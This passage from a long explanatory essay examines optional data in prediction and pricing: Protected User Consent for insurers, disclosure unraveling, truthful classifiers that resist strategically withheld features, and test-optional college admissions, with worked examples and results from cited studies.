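The training method worked less well with shallow trees. COMPAS defendants with a blank had a 79.98% predicted chance of a favourable outcome under PUC and 65.82% under the base model, so leaving the field blank became a considerable advantage. One possible reason is that the software fills blanks with zero, which is also the entry for a defendant with no prior offences, and a shallow tree may not separate the two. This can't be the whole explanation, because PUC also overshot by 8.6% on the income data, where zero hours of work would suggest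 a low income.

Results with several optional features were less consistent. On the California data, with four optional features and a random forest, the base model's error was 6.64. Training on all the copies reduced it to 6.36, but fixed-size sampling raised it to 6.83. The full-feature model's error was 5.69. A shortage of complete records probably contributed to the increase. If people supply each of the four features independently half the time, one original record in 16 is complete, but only one in 81 is complete after fixed-size sampling. The version with all the copies keeps every complete record.

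With extra trees, another method that combines many decision trees, the base model did best on the California data. Its error was 5.83, compared with 7.86 for PUC with all the copies, 9.21 for the sampling version and 7.01 for the full-feature model. The full-feature model is unrestricted and still did worse than the base model, which never saw the optional features, so the restriction can't be the only cause of PUC's higher error. With gradient boosting, both versions of PUC beat the base model on all six datasets. The proof is therefore a poor guide to whether PUC will beat the base model with a particular algorithm and dataset.

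### The missing $100,000

Squared error treats charging too much and charging too little as equally bad, so a model can have a small error and still lose money, as PUC does in the 100-person example. In general, the shortfall per person among people with the same base features is

α(1 − α)(m₀ − m₁)

Protected User Consent creates a shortfall because people who share their data get a discount for costing less than average, while those who don't share pay nothing extra for costing more. For a given difference in average cost between the two groups, the shortfall is largest when half the people share. The base model and the full-feature model both break even.

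The insurer could cover its costs by adding $1,000 to everyone's premium, so that sharers pay $3,000 and non-sharers $5,000. But non-sharers would then pay more than the base price of $4,000, which violates PUC. If non-sharers pay exactly $4,000 and the insurer breaks even, sharers must also pay $4,000 on average. The insurer can then reward some sharers only by charging other sharers more than $4,000, and those customers would do better to withhold. So an insurer can't protect non-sharers, give sharers a discount on average and break even, unless the money comes from elsewhere, such as its profits or customers with different base features.

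Leemann and colleagues measure how much accuracy PUC loses, which doesn't capture this problem. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) distinguishes between premiums that cover the whole portfolio and prices that match each customer's risk. It also considers transfers that change what different groups pay. In those terms, PUC creates a transfer to non-sharers without specifying who pays for it.

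Competition makes it harder to charge sharers for the transfer. If sharers pay $3,000 but cost $2,000, a rival that can identify them can offer $2,500 and still make money. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) explains that in such cases the first insurer keeps a group with higher expected losses than its price assumed, and may have to raise its prices again. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) tests for this danger by ranking customers by the ratio of their price under a benchmark model to their price under a fairer one, to see whom the new prices would attract. Here, if the full-feature model is the benchmark, the ratio is 1 for sharers and 1.5 for non-sharers, so PUC gives its discount to the customers who cost the most to insure.

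### When people share only if it pays

In the examples so far, people share or withhold data for their own reasons. Leemann and colleagues also consider customers who know the price they would get with each choice and share only when it lowers their premium. They prove that PUC is still the most accurate model an insurer can use, as long as non-sharers pay the base price.

Anyone whose price after sharing would be above the base price will withhold, so the insurer can improve on the base model only by offering some people a lower price. With a convex loss, which never falls as a prediction moves further from the best value, a lower price improves accuracy only if the person's expected cost, given b and z, is below the base price. For these people, the most accurate price is that expected cost, and the insurer can charge it because they gain by sharing. Everyone else withholds and pays the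 base price.

Suppose costs are spread evenly from $2,000 to $6,000 among people with the same base features, and the optional feature reveals each person's cost exactly. Everyone below $4,000 shares and pays their own cost. The others withhold and pay $4,000, although their costs average $5,000. PUC again halves the base model's squared error, from about 1.33 to 0.67 with costs measured in thousands of dollars, but the insurer collects an average of $3,500 per person against an average cost of $4,000. If the insurer raised the price for a blank to $5,000, people with costs between $4,000 and $5,000 would start to share, and the average cost of those still withholding would rise to $5,500, which is how unraveling begins. PUC prevents this by fixing the price for a blank at the base price of $4,000.

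Leemann and colleagues simulated such behaviour by deleting an optional value wherever a full-feature model would have given the person a less favourable prediction. They also replaced any PUC prediction that was worse for the person than the base model's. They then measured how often each model ranked two people with different outcomes in the wrong order. On COMPAS, the base model misranked 40.85% of pairs, PUC 34.86% and the full-feature model 32.03%. The base model also misranked the most pairs, and the full-feature model the fewest, on the diabetes and adult data.

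The theorem assumes that people know their predicted price and care about nothing else, which excludes a customer who pays more to keep a secret and one who can't afford the fitness tracker. It also assumes that the insurer cares about accuracy and not about profit, and that among people with the same b and z, sharing is independent of the outcome. This last assumption fails if careful people are both healthier and more willing to fill in forms, and the fitness score doesn't capture their carefulness.

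The theorem also takes as given a base price that a profit-seeking insurer wouldn't choose. *Consumer Consent Regulation* (Strausz, 2025) studies this problem in a model of a monopolist that can use personal data to learn how much each customer is willing to pay. Requiring consent doesn't protect customers in this model, because the firm can set a very high price for anyone who refuses. Everyone then consents and is charged the most they are willing to pay. Requiring a reasonable price for those who refuse, meaning the firm's most profitable price given who refuses, doesn't help either. Refusing signals that a customer would pay more, so the reasonable price rises until almost everyone consents.

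A price cap does work in Strausz's model. If the firm can't charge customers who refuse to share data more than it would have charged everyone without any data, no customer is worse off than in a world without data collection. This is close to PUC's rule for non-sharers. Suppose customers' valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100 and the product costs nothing to make. Without data, the best price is $50, and the firm earns $25 per potential customer. With a cap of $50, customers who value the product at more than $50 refuse to share data and pay $50, while the others consent and pay what it is worth to them. The firm then earns $37.50 per potential customer. Any cap between about $29 and $50 leaves the firm and all its customers at least as well off as they were without data. But a regulator has to know roughly how valuations are distributed to set the cap, and a cap above $50 hurts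 some customers.

Strausz's firm can afford the cap because its customers all cost the same to serve. It uses personal data to learn who will pay more, and it gains new sales to people who would pay less than $50. An insurer, however, uses data to learn which customers will cost more, and when it caps the price for customers who don't share their data, it has to pay their higher claims. This kind of cap leaves Strausz's firm better off but costs the insurer in the example $100,000.

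### When people leave or outcomes stay unknown

PUC sets a non-sharer's premium without using their own choice to withhold, but the premium still depends on how many others withhold, because the base price is an average over everyone in the data with the same base features. In the 100-person example, if 25 non-sharers leave because they dislike being asked about their health and the insurer retrains on the remaining 75 people, the base price falls from $4,000 to $3,333, even though a non-sharer still costs $6,000. If PUC's low price instead attracts 50 more non-sharers from other insurers, the base price rises to $4,667 and the total shortfall grows from $100,000 to $133,333.

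Sometimes the outcomes of non-sharers are missing. A lender that rejects everyone who leaves the savings balance blank never learns which of them would have repaid. The lender can still copy the sharers' records and blank the savings balance in the copies, but it has no outcomes from real non-sharers to add. In the lender's files from the first section, a model trained on sharers alone would predict a 5% default rate for a blank, the same as under conditional parity, when the true base rate is 11%.

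A better algorithm can't recover the true base rate from the sharers' records. The lender would have to approve some non-sharers and wait to see whether they repay, or get their repayment records from another lender. PUC requires a model to ignore an applicant's choice to withhold data, but whoever trains it needs to know whether applicants who withheld data repaid their loans.

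## Classifiers that leave nothing to gain by hiding a feature

Protected User Consent lets a customer with a poor fitness score pay the base price by leaving the score blank. Some decision-makers want the opposite guarantee, that nobody can get a better result by hiding something. In 1981 two economists showed that under certain conditions people disclose everything voluntarily, because others take silence as a bad sign. When those conditions don't hold, a decision-maker can build the guarantee into a classifier, but this also disadvantages people who never had the information.

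### How silence comes to mean the worst

Suppose an insurer has four customers with the same base features. Each has a fitness score that reveals exactly what they will cost: $1,000, $5,000, $6,000 or $7,000. The insurer charges customers who share their score their own cost, and charges those who leave it blank the average cost of that group.

| Customers with a blank | Price for a blank | Who gains by sharing |
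|---|---|---|
| All four | $4,750 | The $1,000 customer |
| $5,000, $6,000 and $7,000 | $6,000 | The $5,000 customer |
| $6,000 and $7,000 | $6,500 | The $6,000 customer |
| $7,000 | $7,000 | Nobody |

The customer with the most to gain shares their score first. This raises the price for everyone who hasn't shared and gives the next customer a reason to share. In the end only the $7,000 customer leaves the score blank, so a blank means the worst possible score.

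Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller whose boxes hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it. If the label is blank, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, a box labeled "at least six" must hold exactly six. Buyers can work this out without going through the rounds in the table, and the seller does best to print the true number.

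Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them. His proof also works for the insurer. Any customer can share, so nobody pays more than their own cost. If the insurer's prices match average costs, total payments equal total costs. Nobody can then be paying less than their own cost either, so hiding gains nothing. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of those. An application form with room for only two test scores would presumably have the same effect.

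These results assume that disclosure is free and that the evidence can be checked, since the insurer would learn nothing from scores that customers could invent. They also assume that every customer has the evidence and that the insurer knows this. As Milgrom points out, the buyer in the model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which would be hard for a real buyer.

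The people who interpret missing information must also be suspicious enough of it. In a laboratory game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. A model trained on the outcomes of people who left fields blank gets similar feedback, but only about how past applicants behaved.

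### What stops the unraveling

Suppose customers need a $600 tracker to share a fitness score. When only the $6,000 and $7,000 customers leave the score blank, the insurer charges $6,500 for a blank. The unraveling stops there, because the $6,000 customer would pay $6,600 in total by sharing. Another outcome is also stable, in which the insurer charges $7,000 for a blank from the start and the $6,000 customer buys the tracker.

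Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, study this in a general model of a company manager who wants a high share price. If x is the company's value, c is the cost of disclosing it and P is the price when the manager stays silent, an equilibrium has to satisfy

P = E[x | x < P + c]

The manager stays silent whenever the value minus the cost of disclosure is below P, and P has to equal the average value of the companies whose managers stay silent. The equation can have several solutions, as in the tracker example. Bertomeu and colleagues show that a cost doesn't always stop unraveling, particularly when very bad outcomes are common. If the fourth customer cost $20,000 instead of $7,000, a blank would cost the last two customers $13,000 each, and the $6,000 customer would pay $600 to disclose. But *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*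 (2026) describes a case in which any cost prevents full disclosure. There, people pay to certify how recent their information is, and as readings get older, the difference in value between one reading and a slightly older one becomes too small to be worth certifying.

A more serious problem for optional data is that some people have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, and Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, studied managers who may have no information and can't prove they have none. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that sellers with sufficiently bad news can then pass as sellers with no news. Bertomeu and colleagues treat this as a special case of disclosure costs, in which the cost is zero for people who have the evidence and infinite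 for everyone else.

Suppose the tracker is free again and there are four more customers, who don't have one and cost $4,750 each. The $1,000 and $5,000 customers still share their data. The $6,000 and $7,000 customers now leave the field blank, as do the four without trackers, and all six are charged their average cost, $5,333. The $6,000 and $7,000 customers pay less than they cost, and each person without a tracker pays $583 too much. With forty such people instead of four, the $5,000 customer would also leave the field blank, but the price for a blank would be only $4,837. So when more people lack the evidence, more of those who have it can gain by hiding it, but each person without it is overcharged less.

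### A high ACT score and no SAT

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies the same problem from the model trainer's side. A college has records of past applicants who reported every SAT and ACT score they had, along with the right decision for each applicant. It trains a classifier on these records and announces the rule. Future applicants then choose which scores to send, so the pattern of blanks depends on the classifier. The problem is difficult because some applicants really did take only one test. If every past applicant had taken both, the college could force all applicants to reveal their scores by rejecting anyone with a blank.

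In their example each score is high or low, and the eight possible records are equally common.

| SAT | ACT | Chance that the applicant should get in | Ideal decision if nobody hides | Best decision when applicants can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 90% | Accept | Accept |
| High | Low | 70% | Accept | Accept |
| Low | High | 30% | Reject | Reject |
| Low | Low | 10% | Reject | Reject |
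| High | Blank | 60% | Accept | Accept |
| Blank | High | 60% | Accept | **Reject** |
| Low | Blank | 20% | Reject | Reject |
| Blank | Low | 20% | Reject | Reject |

If nobody hid scores, the college would make the fewest mistakes by accepting applicants who have only a high ACT score, and it would misjudge 25% of all applicants. But under this rule, an applicant with a low SAT score and a high ACT score can get in by leaving out the SAT score. Once applicants do this, the college misjudges 30%. It does best by rejecting everyone who sends only a high ACT score, which lowers the error rate to 27.5%.

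Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier truthful if removing features never improves the result. With 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, this means

f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever x′ is x with some features removed

The college loses nothing by considering only truthful classifiers. Under any other classifier, applicants try every version of their record and end up with the best result available. The college could give them that result directly, by defining a new classifier f′(x) as the largest f(x′) among all the versions of x. Hiding a feature no longer helps under f′, and everyone gets the same decision as before. (This works because removing features in several steps achieves nothing that an applicant couldn't achieve in one.)

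The college has no reason to break this rule if every applicant with a low SAT score and a high ACT score leaves out the SAT score. These applicants lose nothing by doing so, and the average chance of deserving a place among everyone who sends only a high ACT score is then 45%, so rejecting the group is the college's best response. If everyone reported honestly, the chance would be 60%, and the college would be tempted to accept the group. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) cites a series of papers, beginning in 2004, that identify more general conditions under which a decision-maker gains nothing by committing to a rule in advance.

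### Three ways to build a truthful classifier

Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every truthful classifier combines one or more smaller classifiers, each of which uses a fixed set of features and rejects anyone who is missing any of them. The college accepts an applicant if at least one of the smaller classifiers does, so the overall decision is the maximum of their decisions. An extra feature can qualify an applicant for more of these classifiers but can't disqualify them from any, so applicants have no reason to hide it. In the SAT and ACT example, the best truthful rule needs only one smaller classifier, which accepts anyone with a high SAT score. This rule ignores the ACT, even though a high ACT score is good evidence when it is an applicant's only score.

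The minimum-cut method finds the best truthful classifier when the college knows how common each record is and how often each kind of applicant should get in. It represents the records as points in a network between a rejection endpoint and an acceptance endpoint. Separating the endpoints means cutting one link at every record, and each link's weight is the error from giving that record the corresponding decision. Links that cannot be cut prevent the classifier from accepting a record with a blank while rejecting a fuller version of it.

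The two conflicting records belong to an applicant with only a high ACT score and one who also has a low SAT score. Accepting the first and rejecting the second would add 8.75 percentage points to the error rate, but an uncuttable link rules this out. Rejecting both adds 11.25 points and accepting both adds 13.75, so the permitted cut that adds the least error rejects both. Standard algorithms find such a cut quickly. The method's weakness is that it learns about each exact record separately. If two features can take any value between 0 and 1, a new applicant will almost never match anyone in the training data, and the classifier will have no basis for a decision.

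Hill-climbing builds the smaller classifiers directly. The college chooses some sets of features and trains an ordinary model for each. It then retrains each model in turn, using only the people whom all the other models reject, because those are the only people whose result the model can change. Retraining never raises the number of errors on the training data, so the process eventually stops. In the experiments it usually took no more than five passes. There are usually too many possible sets to use them all, so the college has to choose a few, and the result may not be the best truthful classifier.

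The third method is logistic regression with non-negative weights. The college codes every feature as zero or a positive number and a blank as zero. During training, the algorithm resets to zero any weight that turns negative. Removing a feature therefore can't raise an applicant's score. A feature that counts against an applicant, such as debt, would get no weight, so the college can add a reversed copy that is high when debt is low, or split the feature into ranges and give each range its own weight. The insurer's customers worked out for themselves that a blank counts for no more than the worst value, and this method makes that rule explicit.

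### Results on credit records

Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested the methods on four credit datasets, from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan. They discarded records until half the applicants in each dataset were creditworthy, so guessing would be right half the time. This left between 600 and 13,272 people in each dataset. They then deleted 20% of all values at random to simulate unintentional gaps. In the test with strategic hiding, simulated applicants withheld values whenever doing so turned a rejection into an acceptance.

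They compared their methods with two ordinary ones. One fills in missing values with the average or most common value, then applies logistic regression. The other trains a separate logistic regression for each combination of available features. This table gives the percentage of correct decisions with four features. The truthful methods have one row each because hiding features doesn't change their results.

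| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing | 79.2 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 64.8 |
| Minimum cut | 77.0 | 58.0 | 50.1 | 65.2 |
| Non-negative weights | 78.8 | 65.4 | 63.9 | 49.9 |
| Imputation, nobody hides | 79.6 | 66.3 | 71.4 | 67.0 |
| Imputation, applicants hide | 79.1 | 58.0 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Separate models, nobody hides | 80.8 | 63.1 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| Separate models, applicants hide | 54.5 | 50.8 | 51.1 | 59.0 |

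Separate models do badly because applicants can look for a combination of features whose model happens to accept them. Imputation does better. On the Australian and Polish data, it matches hill-climbing even when applicants hide features, because the filled-in values there happen to count against them. Minimum cut is no better than guessing on the Polish data, where all four features are continuous, but it reaches 69.2% after the researchers split the features into ranges.

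The case for truthful methods is much stronger when the model uses every feature, which gives applicants more to hide. Here the researchers had again split the numerical features into ranges:

| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights | 80.5 | 65.3 | 77.3 | 66.7 |
| Imputation, nobody hides | 80.9 | 65.9 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Imputation, applicants hide | 72.3 | 55.4 | 50.3 | 50.1 |

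Non-negative weights lower accuracy by 0.4 to 3 percentage points when nobody hides anything, while imputation loses 8.6 to 28 points when everyone hides a feature whenever doing so helps them. A lender that expects even moderate hiding would probably accept the smaller loss from non-negative weights.

But the simulated applicants know the model exactly, can hide values without penalty and do so whenever it helps them, so the losses from hiding are close to a worst case. The training data also contain no strategic hiding, whereas the data of a lender that has accepted optional data for years would. Krishnaswamy and colleagues leave that problem for later work. They also deleted values at random, so the blanks in the training data carry no information about the applicant.

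Keeping a model secret may not help a lender prevent hiding, judging by research on a related problem in which people change their features instead of withholding them. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, 2025) studies people who can't see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of past ones. The decision-maker can then make many more mistakes than if it had published the classifier. One factor by which mistakes can grow is the largest number of different records that people can make look the same. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), the decision-maker chooses how much to reveal about the classifier while training it. A lender with a truthful classifier doesn't have to decide how much to reveal, because applicants can safely report everything even if they know nothing about the classifier.

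### Who pays for the protection

In the SAT and ACT example, protecting the classifier against hiding raises the college's error rate by 2.5 percentage points. The whole increase comes from rejecting applicants with a high ACT score and no SAT score, who make up an eighth of all applicants and 60% of whom should get in. Applicants who might have hidden a low SAT score are no worse off than under the ideal rule, which would also reject them.

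Any truthful classifier can have a similar effect. As Leemann and colleagues warned, if sharing a feature can never hurt, leaving it blank can't do better than reporting the worst possible value, even for someone who never had the feature. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm people with more missing data, and compare them to immigrants who can't get a credit card because they have no credit history. They argue that some of this harm is inevitable, because if an applicant could get in with every feature blank, everyone could get in by leaving everything blank.

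This reply is right that the college can't treat two identical applications differently, but the college could accept both instead of rejecting both. Accepting both is also truthful, and the example's numbers only narrowly favour rejection. The college should accept both if it thought wrongly rejecting someone was about 22% worse than wrongly accepting someone, or if applicants with only a high ACT score outnumbered those who also had a low SAT score by more than two to one. The harm to people without an SAT score therefore depends partly on how the college chooses to weigh its mistakes.

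The college could avoid the choice if it had evidence about who took the SAT. The testing company could send it a list of everyone who took the test, or a school could confirm that it offered only the ACT. The college could then accept applicants with high ACT scores who had never taken the SAT, and its error rate would fall back to 25%. It could also pay for every applicant to take both tests and reject anyone who left a score out, but then the scores would no longer be optional. Neither approach would help an applicant who would rather keep a good SAT score private.

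Proving that something doesn't exist is often harder than proving that it does. A borrower can show a lender a bank statement, but would need a register covering every bank to prove that they have no savings account. Proof can also hurt people who can't get it. If three of the insurer's four customers without trackers can prove that they don't have one, the insurer can charge them $4,750 each. The fourth is then priced together with the two customers who are hiding bad scores, and the price for a blank rises from $5,333 to $5,917.

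## Test-optional admissions: colleges and missing SAT scores

A college that makes the SAT optional has to decide what to assume about an applicant who doesn't send a score. The SAT and the ACT are the two standard tests for college entry in the United States, and SAT scores run from 400 to 1600. Many colleges promise that a missing score won't count against an applicant. The University of Southern California, for example, told applicants that they would "not be penalized or put at a disadvantage" for withholding one. This promise presumably rules out treating a blank as a terrible score, but it doesn't specify what an admissions officer should assume instead.

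Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2024), in *Test-Optional Admissions*, interpret such promises as a rule of no adverse inference. The college fills the blank with the score it would expect from the rest of the application, and disregards the decision to withhold. With b for the base features, z for the score and A = 0 for a blank, it imputes

E[z | b] instead of E[z | b, A = 0]

Suppose that applicants with the same grades and courses have SAT scores spread evenly from 1200 to 1600. The college imputes a score of 1400 for anyone who doesn't submit one. Applicants who scored lower do better by withholding their scores, so the true average among non-sharers is 1300. The college can work this out, but it has promised to act as if non-sharers left the field blank for no particular reason.

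Other imputation rules tend not to last. If the college imputed the non-sharers' true average of 1300, unraveling would follow. If it imputed the sharers' average of 1500, applicants with scores between 1400 and 1500 would stop sharing. The sharers' average would then rise to 1550, and eventually nobody would share. Dessein and colleagues conclude that imputing the non-sharers' average amounts to requiring the test, while imputing the sharers' average amounts to ignoring it.

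The no-adverse-inference rule is neutral only about the choice to withhold a score. A college that follows it will impute a higher score to an applicant from a school where most students do well on the SAT than to one with the same grades from a school where few do. The college could use only some of the base features to impute scores, such as grades, and the law may forbid it to use race. At the extreme, it could impute the same score to everyone.

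### Averaging scores and averaging outcomes

Protected User Consent (PUC) also ignores the choice to withhold, but it averages outcomes rather than scores. Suppose that scores of 1200, 1400 and 1600 are equally common among applicants with the same base features, and that their chances of passing every first-year course are 30%, 80% and 90%. Under the no-adverse-inference rule, the college imputes the average score, 1400, to a non-sharer and predicts an 80% chance. Under PUC, it predicts the average of the three chances, about 67%. The two rules agree if an extra point raises the chance of passing by the same amount anywhere on the scale and a given score implies the same chance for sharers and non-sharers.

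A larger difference appears when the college turns predictions into decisions. In the model that Dessein and colleagues use, the college has to treat an imputed 1400 exactly like a submitted 1400, and it can't treat a lower submitted score any better. But it can choose to reject both. In this invented example, the college wants applicants whose score is above 1350, whatever their grades:

| Grades | Range of scores | Imputed score | Non-sharers' true average | Decision on non-sharers | Effect compared with a required test |
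|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 1000–1400 | 1200 | 1100 | Reject | None |
| Middling | 1200–1600 | 1400 | 1300 | Reject | Those with 1350–1400 lose a place |
| Stronger | 1300–1600 | 1450 | 1375 | Accept | Those with 1300–1350 gain a place |

An applicant with middling grades and a score of 1380 would get in if the test were compulsory. Under the test-optional policy, the college rejects everyone with middling grades and an imputed score of 1400, because it knows that these applicants actually average 1300. To keep its promise, it must also reject anyone with the same grades who submits 1380. Dessein and colleagues find that, in general, no adverse inference helps applicants with strong records and low scores, hurts those with middling records and middling scores, and changes nothing for the others.

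Under PUC, the college would judge non-sharers with middling grades by the average SAT score of everyone with those grades, 1400, and would admit them all. Both PUC and the no-adverse-inference rule bar the college from imputing the non-sharers' true average, but only the no-adverse-inference rule lets it raise the cutoff in response to that average.

### Why would a college want less information?

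A college that thinks the SAT favours rich applicants can keep using it and read each score in the light of the applicant's school and neighbourhood, or give scores very little weight. *The Test-Optional Puzzle*, by Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, proves that a college that requires scores can always do at least as well as it would under a test-optional policy. The college could replace any such policy by requiring every score and asking applicants whether they would have sent it if it had been optional. If an applicant says no, the college ignores the score and decides as it would have with a blank. Applicants then have the same chances as before, so they study and apply in the same way and say yes only if they would have sent the score, and the college admits the same people. It would usually find some better use for the extra information.

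The proof holds even if some students find it much harder than others to prepare for the test, and even if the college can't tell who they are. But it assumes that the college can choose any admission rule and keep to it, that students respond only to their chances of admission, and that taking the test costs nothing apart from the preparation. Real colleges may have reasons to go test-optional because one of these assumptions fails:

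- Some students refuse on principle to apply to a college that requires a test.
- A college may want to show applicants that it cares about qualities that tests don't measure.
- Its admissions officers may give scores more weight than it would like.
- It may want to move up the rankings, since the average score it reports will rise if applicants with low scores withhold them.

A college that can't keep its promises doesn't gain from making the test optional either, because unraveling would make everyone submit. But in practice many applicants don't submit scores, and Dessein and colleagues cite a figure of 43% for 2022–23 among users of the Common Application, a shared form that over 900 colleges accept. Many applicants apparently believe the promises, at least in part.

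### Fencers, New Jerseyans and the public

Dessein and colleagues offer social pressure as another explanation. Alumni, parents, politicians and judges have views about whom a college should admit. In the model, the public judges each decision on the information the college has, and the harm to the college grows in proportion to how strongly the public disagrees.

Hiding scores can lower this cost even if the college's decisions stay the same. Suppose scores run evenly from 0 to 100, the public wants the college to admit applicants above 40, and the college intends to admit everyone. If the scores are visible, each applicant with a score t below 40 causes disagreement of 40 − t. The average over all applicants is

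∫₀⁴⁰ (40 − t)/100 dt = 8

If the scores are hidden, the public judges every applicant as having the average score of 50 and has no objection to admitting them, so the disagreement falls from 8 to 0. If the college instead rejected everyone, hiding the scores would reduce the disagreement from 18 to 10. In both cases the public evaluates the good and bad scores together, so they partly cancel out. The public in this model knows exactly what a blank implies on average, so it isn't fooled.

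Dessein and colleagues give the example of a college that likes fencers more than the public does. The college announces that it will impute a very high score to any fencer who withholds one. No fencer then shares a score, and the college admits them all. It has to take some fencers with very low scores, but those with high scores make the group acceptable to the public.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the college wants fencers who score above 10, while the public wants only those above 40. The college gives the public's wishes the same weight as its own, and its gain from each admitted fencer is the fencer's score minus 10. If it requires scores, it compromises on a cutoff of 25, and its average gain per applicant is 38.25 points after subtracting a penalty for disagreeing with the public. If it hides the scores and admits everyone, it gets 40. Without public pressure, it would require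 scores, reject fencers below 10 and get 40.5. So pressure from people who want fewer weak fencers leads the college to admit every fencer who applies. Dessein and colleagues suggest that students who press their college to admit fewer children of alumni could fail in the same way.

For applicants from New Jersey the college is stricter than the public. It wants scores above 55, and the public would accept anyone above 25. With a required test, it might compromise on 40. If scores run evenly from 0 to 100, the college does best under a test-optional policy by imputing 50 and rejecting everyone who withholds. The rejected applicants average 25, so the public doesn't object. New Jerseyans with scores between 40 and 50 lose the places they would have had if the test had been compulsory. (By coincidence, no adverse inference would also impute 50 here.)

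When the college can choose what to impute, a test-optional policy never hurts groups that the college favours more than the public does, never helps groups that it favours less, and never benefits the public. In a related example, banning affirmative action makes a college stop looking at scores. The college wants to admit more students from a group with lower average scores, but it may no longer consider group membership directly. It therefore wants to give scores less weight than the public would, and hiding them lets it do so with less criticism. A ban on preferences for the children of alumni could have the opposite effect, since these applicants often have higher scores than others.

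The social-pressure model shows how a college could gain from not seeing scores, but there is little direct evidence that colleges go test-optional for this reason. Dessein and colleagues point to a 2022 Pew survey in which 39% of respondents wanted test scores to be a major factor in admissions and another 46% a minor one, while only about a quarter thought that race or family ties to the college should count at all. Colleges therefore have disagreement to avoid, but the explanation depends on the public judging a college only by what the college knew. If people blamed the college for decisions they would have disliked had they seen the scores, hiding the scores wouldn't help. The model also has no limit on places, so admitting extra fencers doesn't displace other applicants.

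### Applicants who can't take the test

The proof that colleges should require scores assumes that everyone can take the test. Dessein and colleagues think this is roughly right outside a pandemic. The SAT takes about three hours and costs $60, and low-income students can have the fee waived. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2026) gives the barriers more weight. It cites an estimate by the economist Joshua Hyman that for every ten poor students who score well enough for college, another five would do so but take neither the SAT nor the ACT. The fee and the time may well be enough to deter a student who doesn't expect to be admitted anywhere.

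In their model, two groups of students have the same spread of skill, with variance σ². The college sees several noisy signals of each student's skill, such as grades, recommendation letters and perhaps a test score. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its noise. If P is the total precision of a student's signals, the college's best estimates of skill in that group have variance

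σ² × P / (1/σ² + P)

With no information, P is zero, and the college estimates that everyone in the group is average. As P grows, the estimates spread out towards the students' true skills. A selective college admits only the students with the highest estimates, so it takes fewer from a group it knows less about, even though the group is just as skilled. Garg and colleagues are thinking of disadvantaged students whose schools and teachers the college doesn't know. The college can correct for recommendation letters that are always too harsh on one group, but not for a lack of information in them.

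For example, let σ² be 1 and let the groups be equal in size. Everything apart from the test has a total precision of 3 for the advantaged group and 1 for the disadvantaged group, and the test has a precision of 1 for both. The college has places for a tenth of all students. Working through the formula gives these results:

| Policy | Disadvantaged students who can take the test | Their share of places |
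|---|---|---|
| Test required | All | 45% |
| Test required | Two-thirds | 36% |
| Test dropped for everyone | Makes no difference | 39% |

Dropping the test therefore helps the disadvantaged group if fewer than about 76% of its members can take it, and hurts it otherwise. Garg and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in general, as does a similar one for the average skill of the students admitted from each group. If everyone can take the test, dropping it always lowers the average skill of those admitted.

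The model compares requiring the test with ignoring it. A test-optional college sees the scores that applicants choose to send, so it loses less information than one that ignores the test, but it has to decide what a missing score means. Some applicants who send no score never took the test, and others are hiding a bad result. A college that draws no adverse inference from a missing score is close to correct about applicants who never had a chance to take the test, if access to the test was unrelated to how well they would have done.

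A college's best policy also depends on its rivals. Garg and colleagues consider students who pay to take a test that only the better of two colleges requires. Suppose a place at the better college is worth 3, a place at the other is worth 2, and the test costs 0.5. A student whose grades guarantee a place at the other college gains only 1 by getting into the better one, so the test is worth taking only if the chance of getting in is above 50%. A student whose grades aren't good enough for the other college gains 3, so the test is worth taking if the chance is above 17%. Some students with weaker grades therefore take the test while some with stronger grades skip it. In simulations with these values, both colleges chose to require the test when it cost 0.5 and to drop it when it cost 2.

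Dessein and colleagues add that a test-optional college may lose its highest-scoring non-sharers to a college that sees their scores. For example, half of the non-sharers it admits might have scored 1400 and the other half 1300. If a rival also admits those with 1400 and half of them go there, the non-sharers who enrol at the test-optional college average 1333 instead of 1350.

### Who sends a score

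McManus, Howell and Hurwitz (2023), in *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores*, studied what applicants did when most colleges first made the test optional. Howell and Hurwitz work for the College Board, which runs the SAT, so the researchers could see scores that the colleges couldn't. Their data cover 275,920 American applicants who had taken the SAT and sent 503,247 applications to 50 colleges for entry in autumn 2021. The colleges admitted 43% of applicants on average. The study leaves out students without an SAT score, so its results don't cover the people in Garg and colleagues' model who can't take the test.

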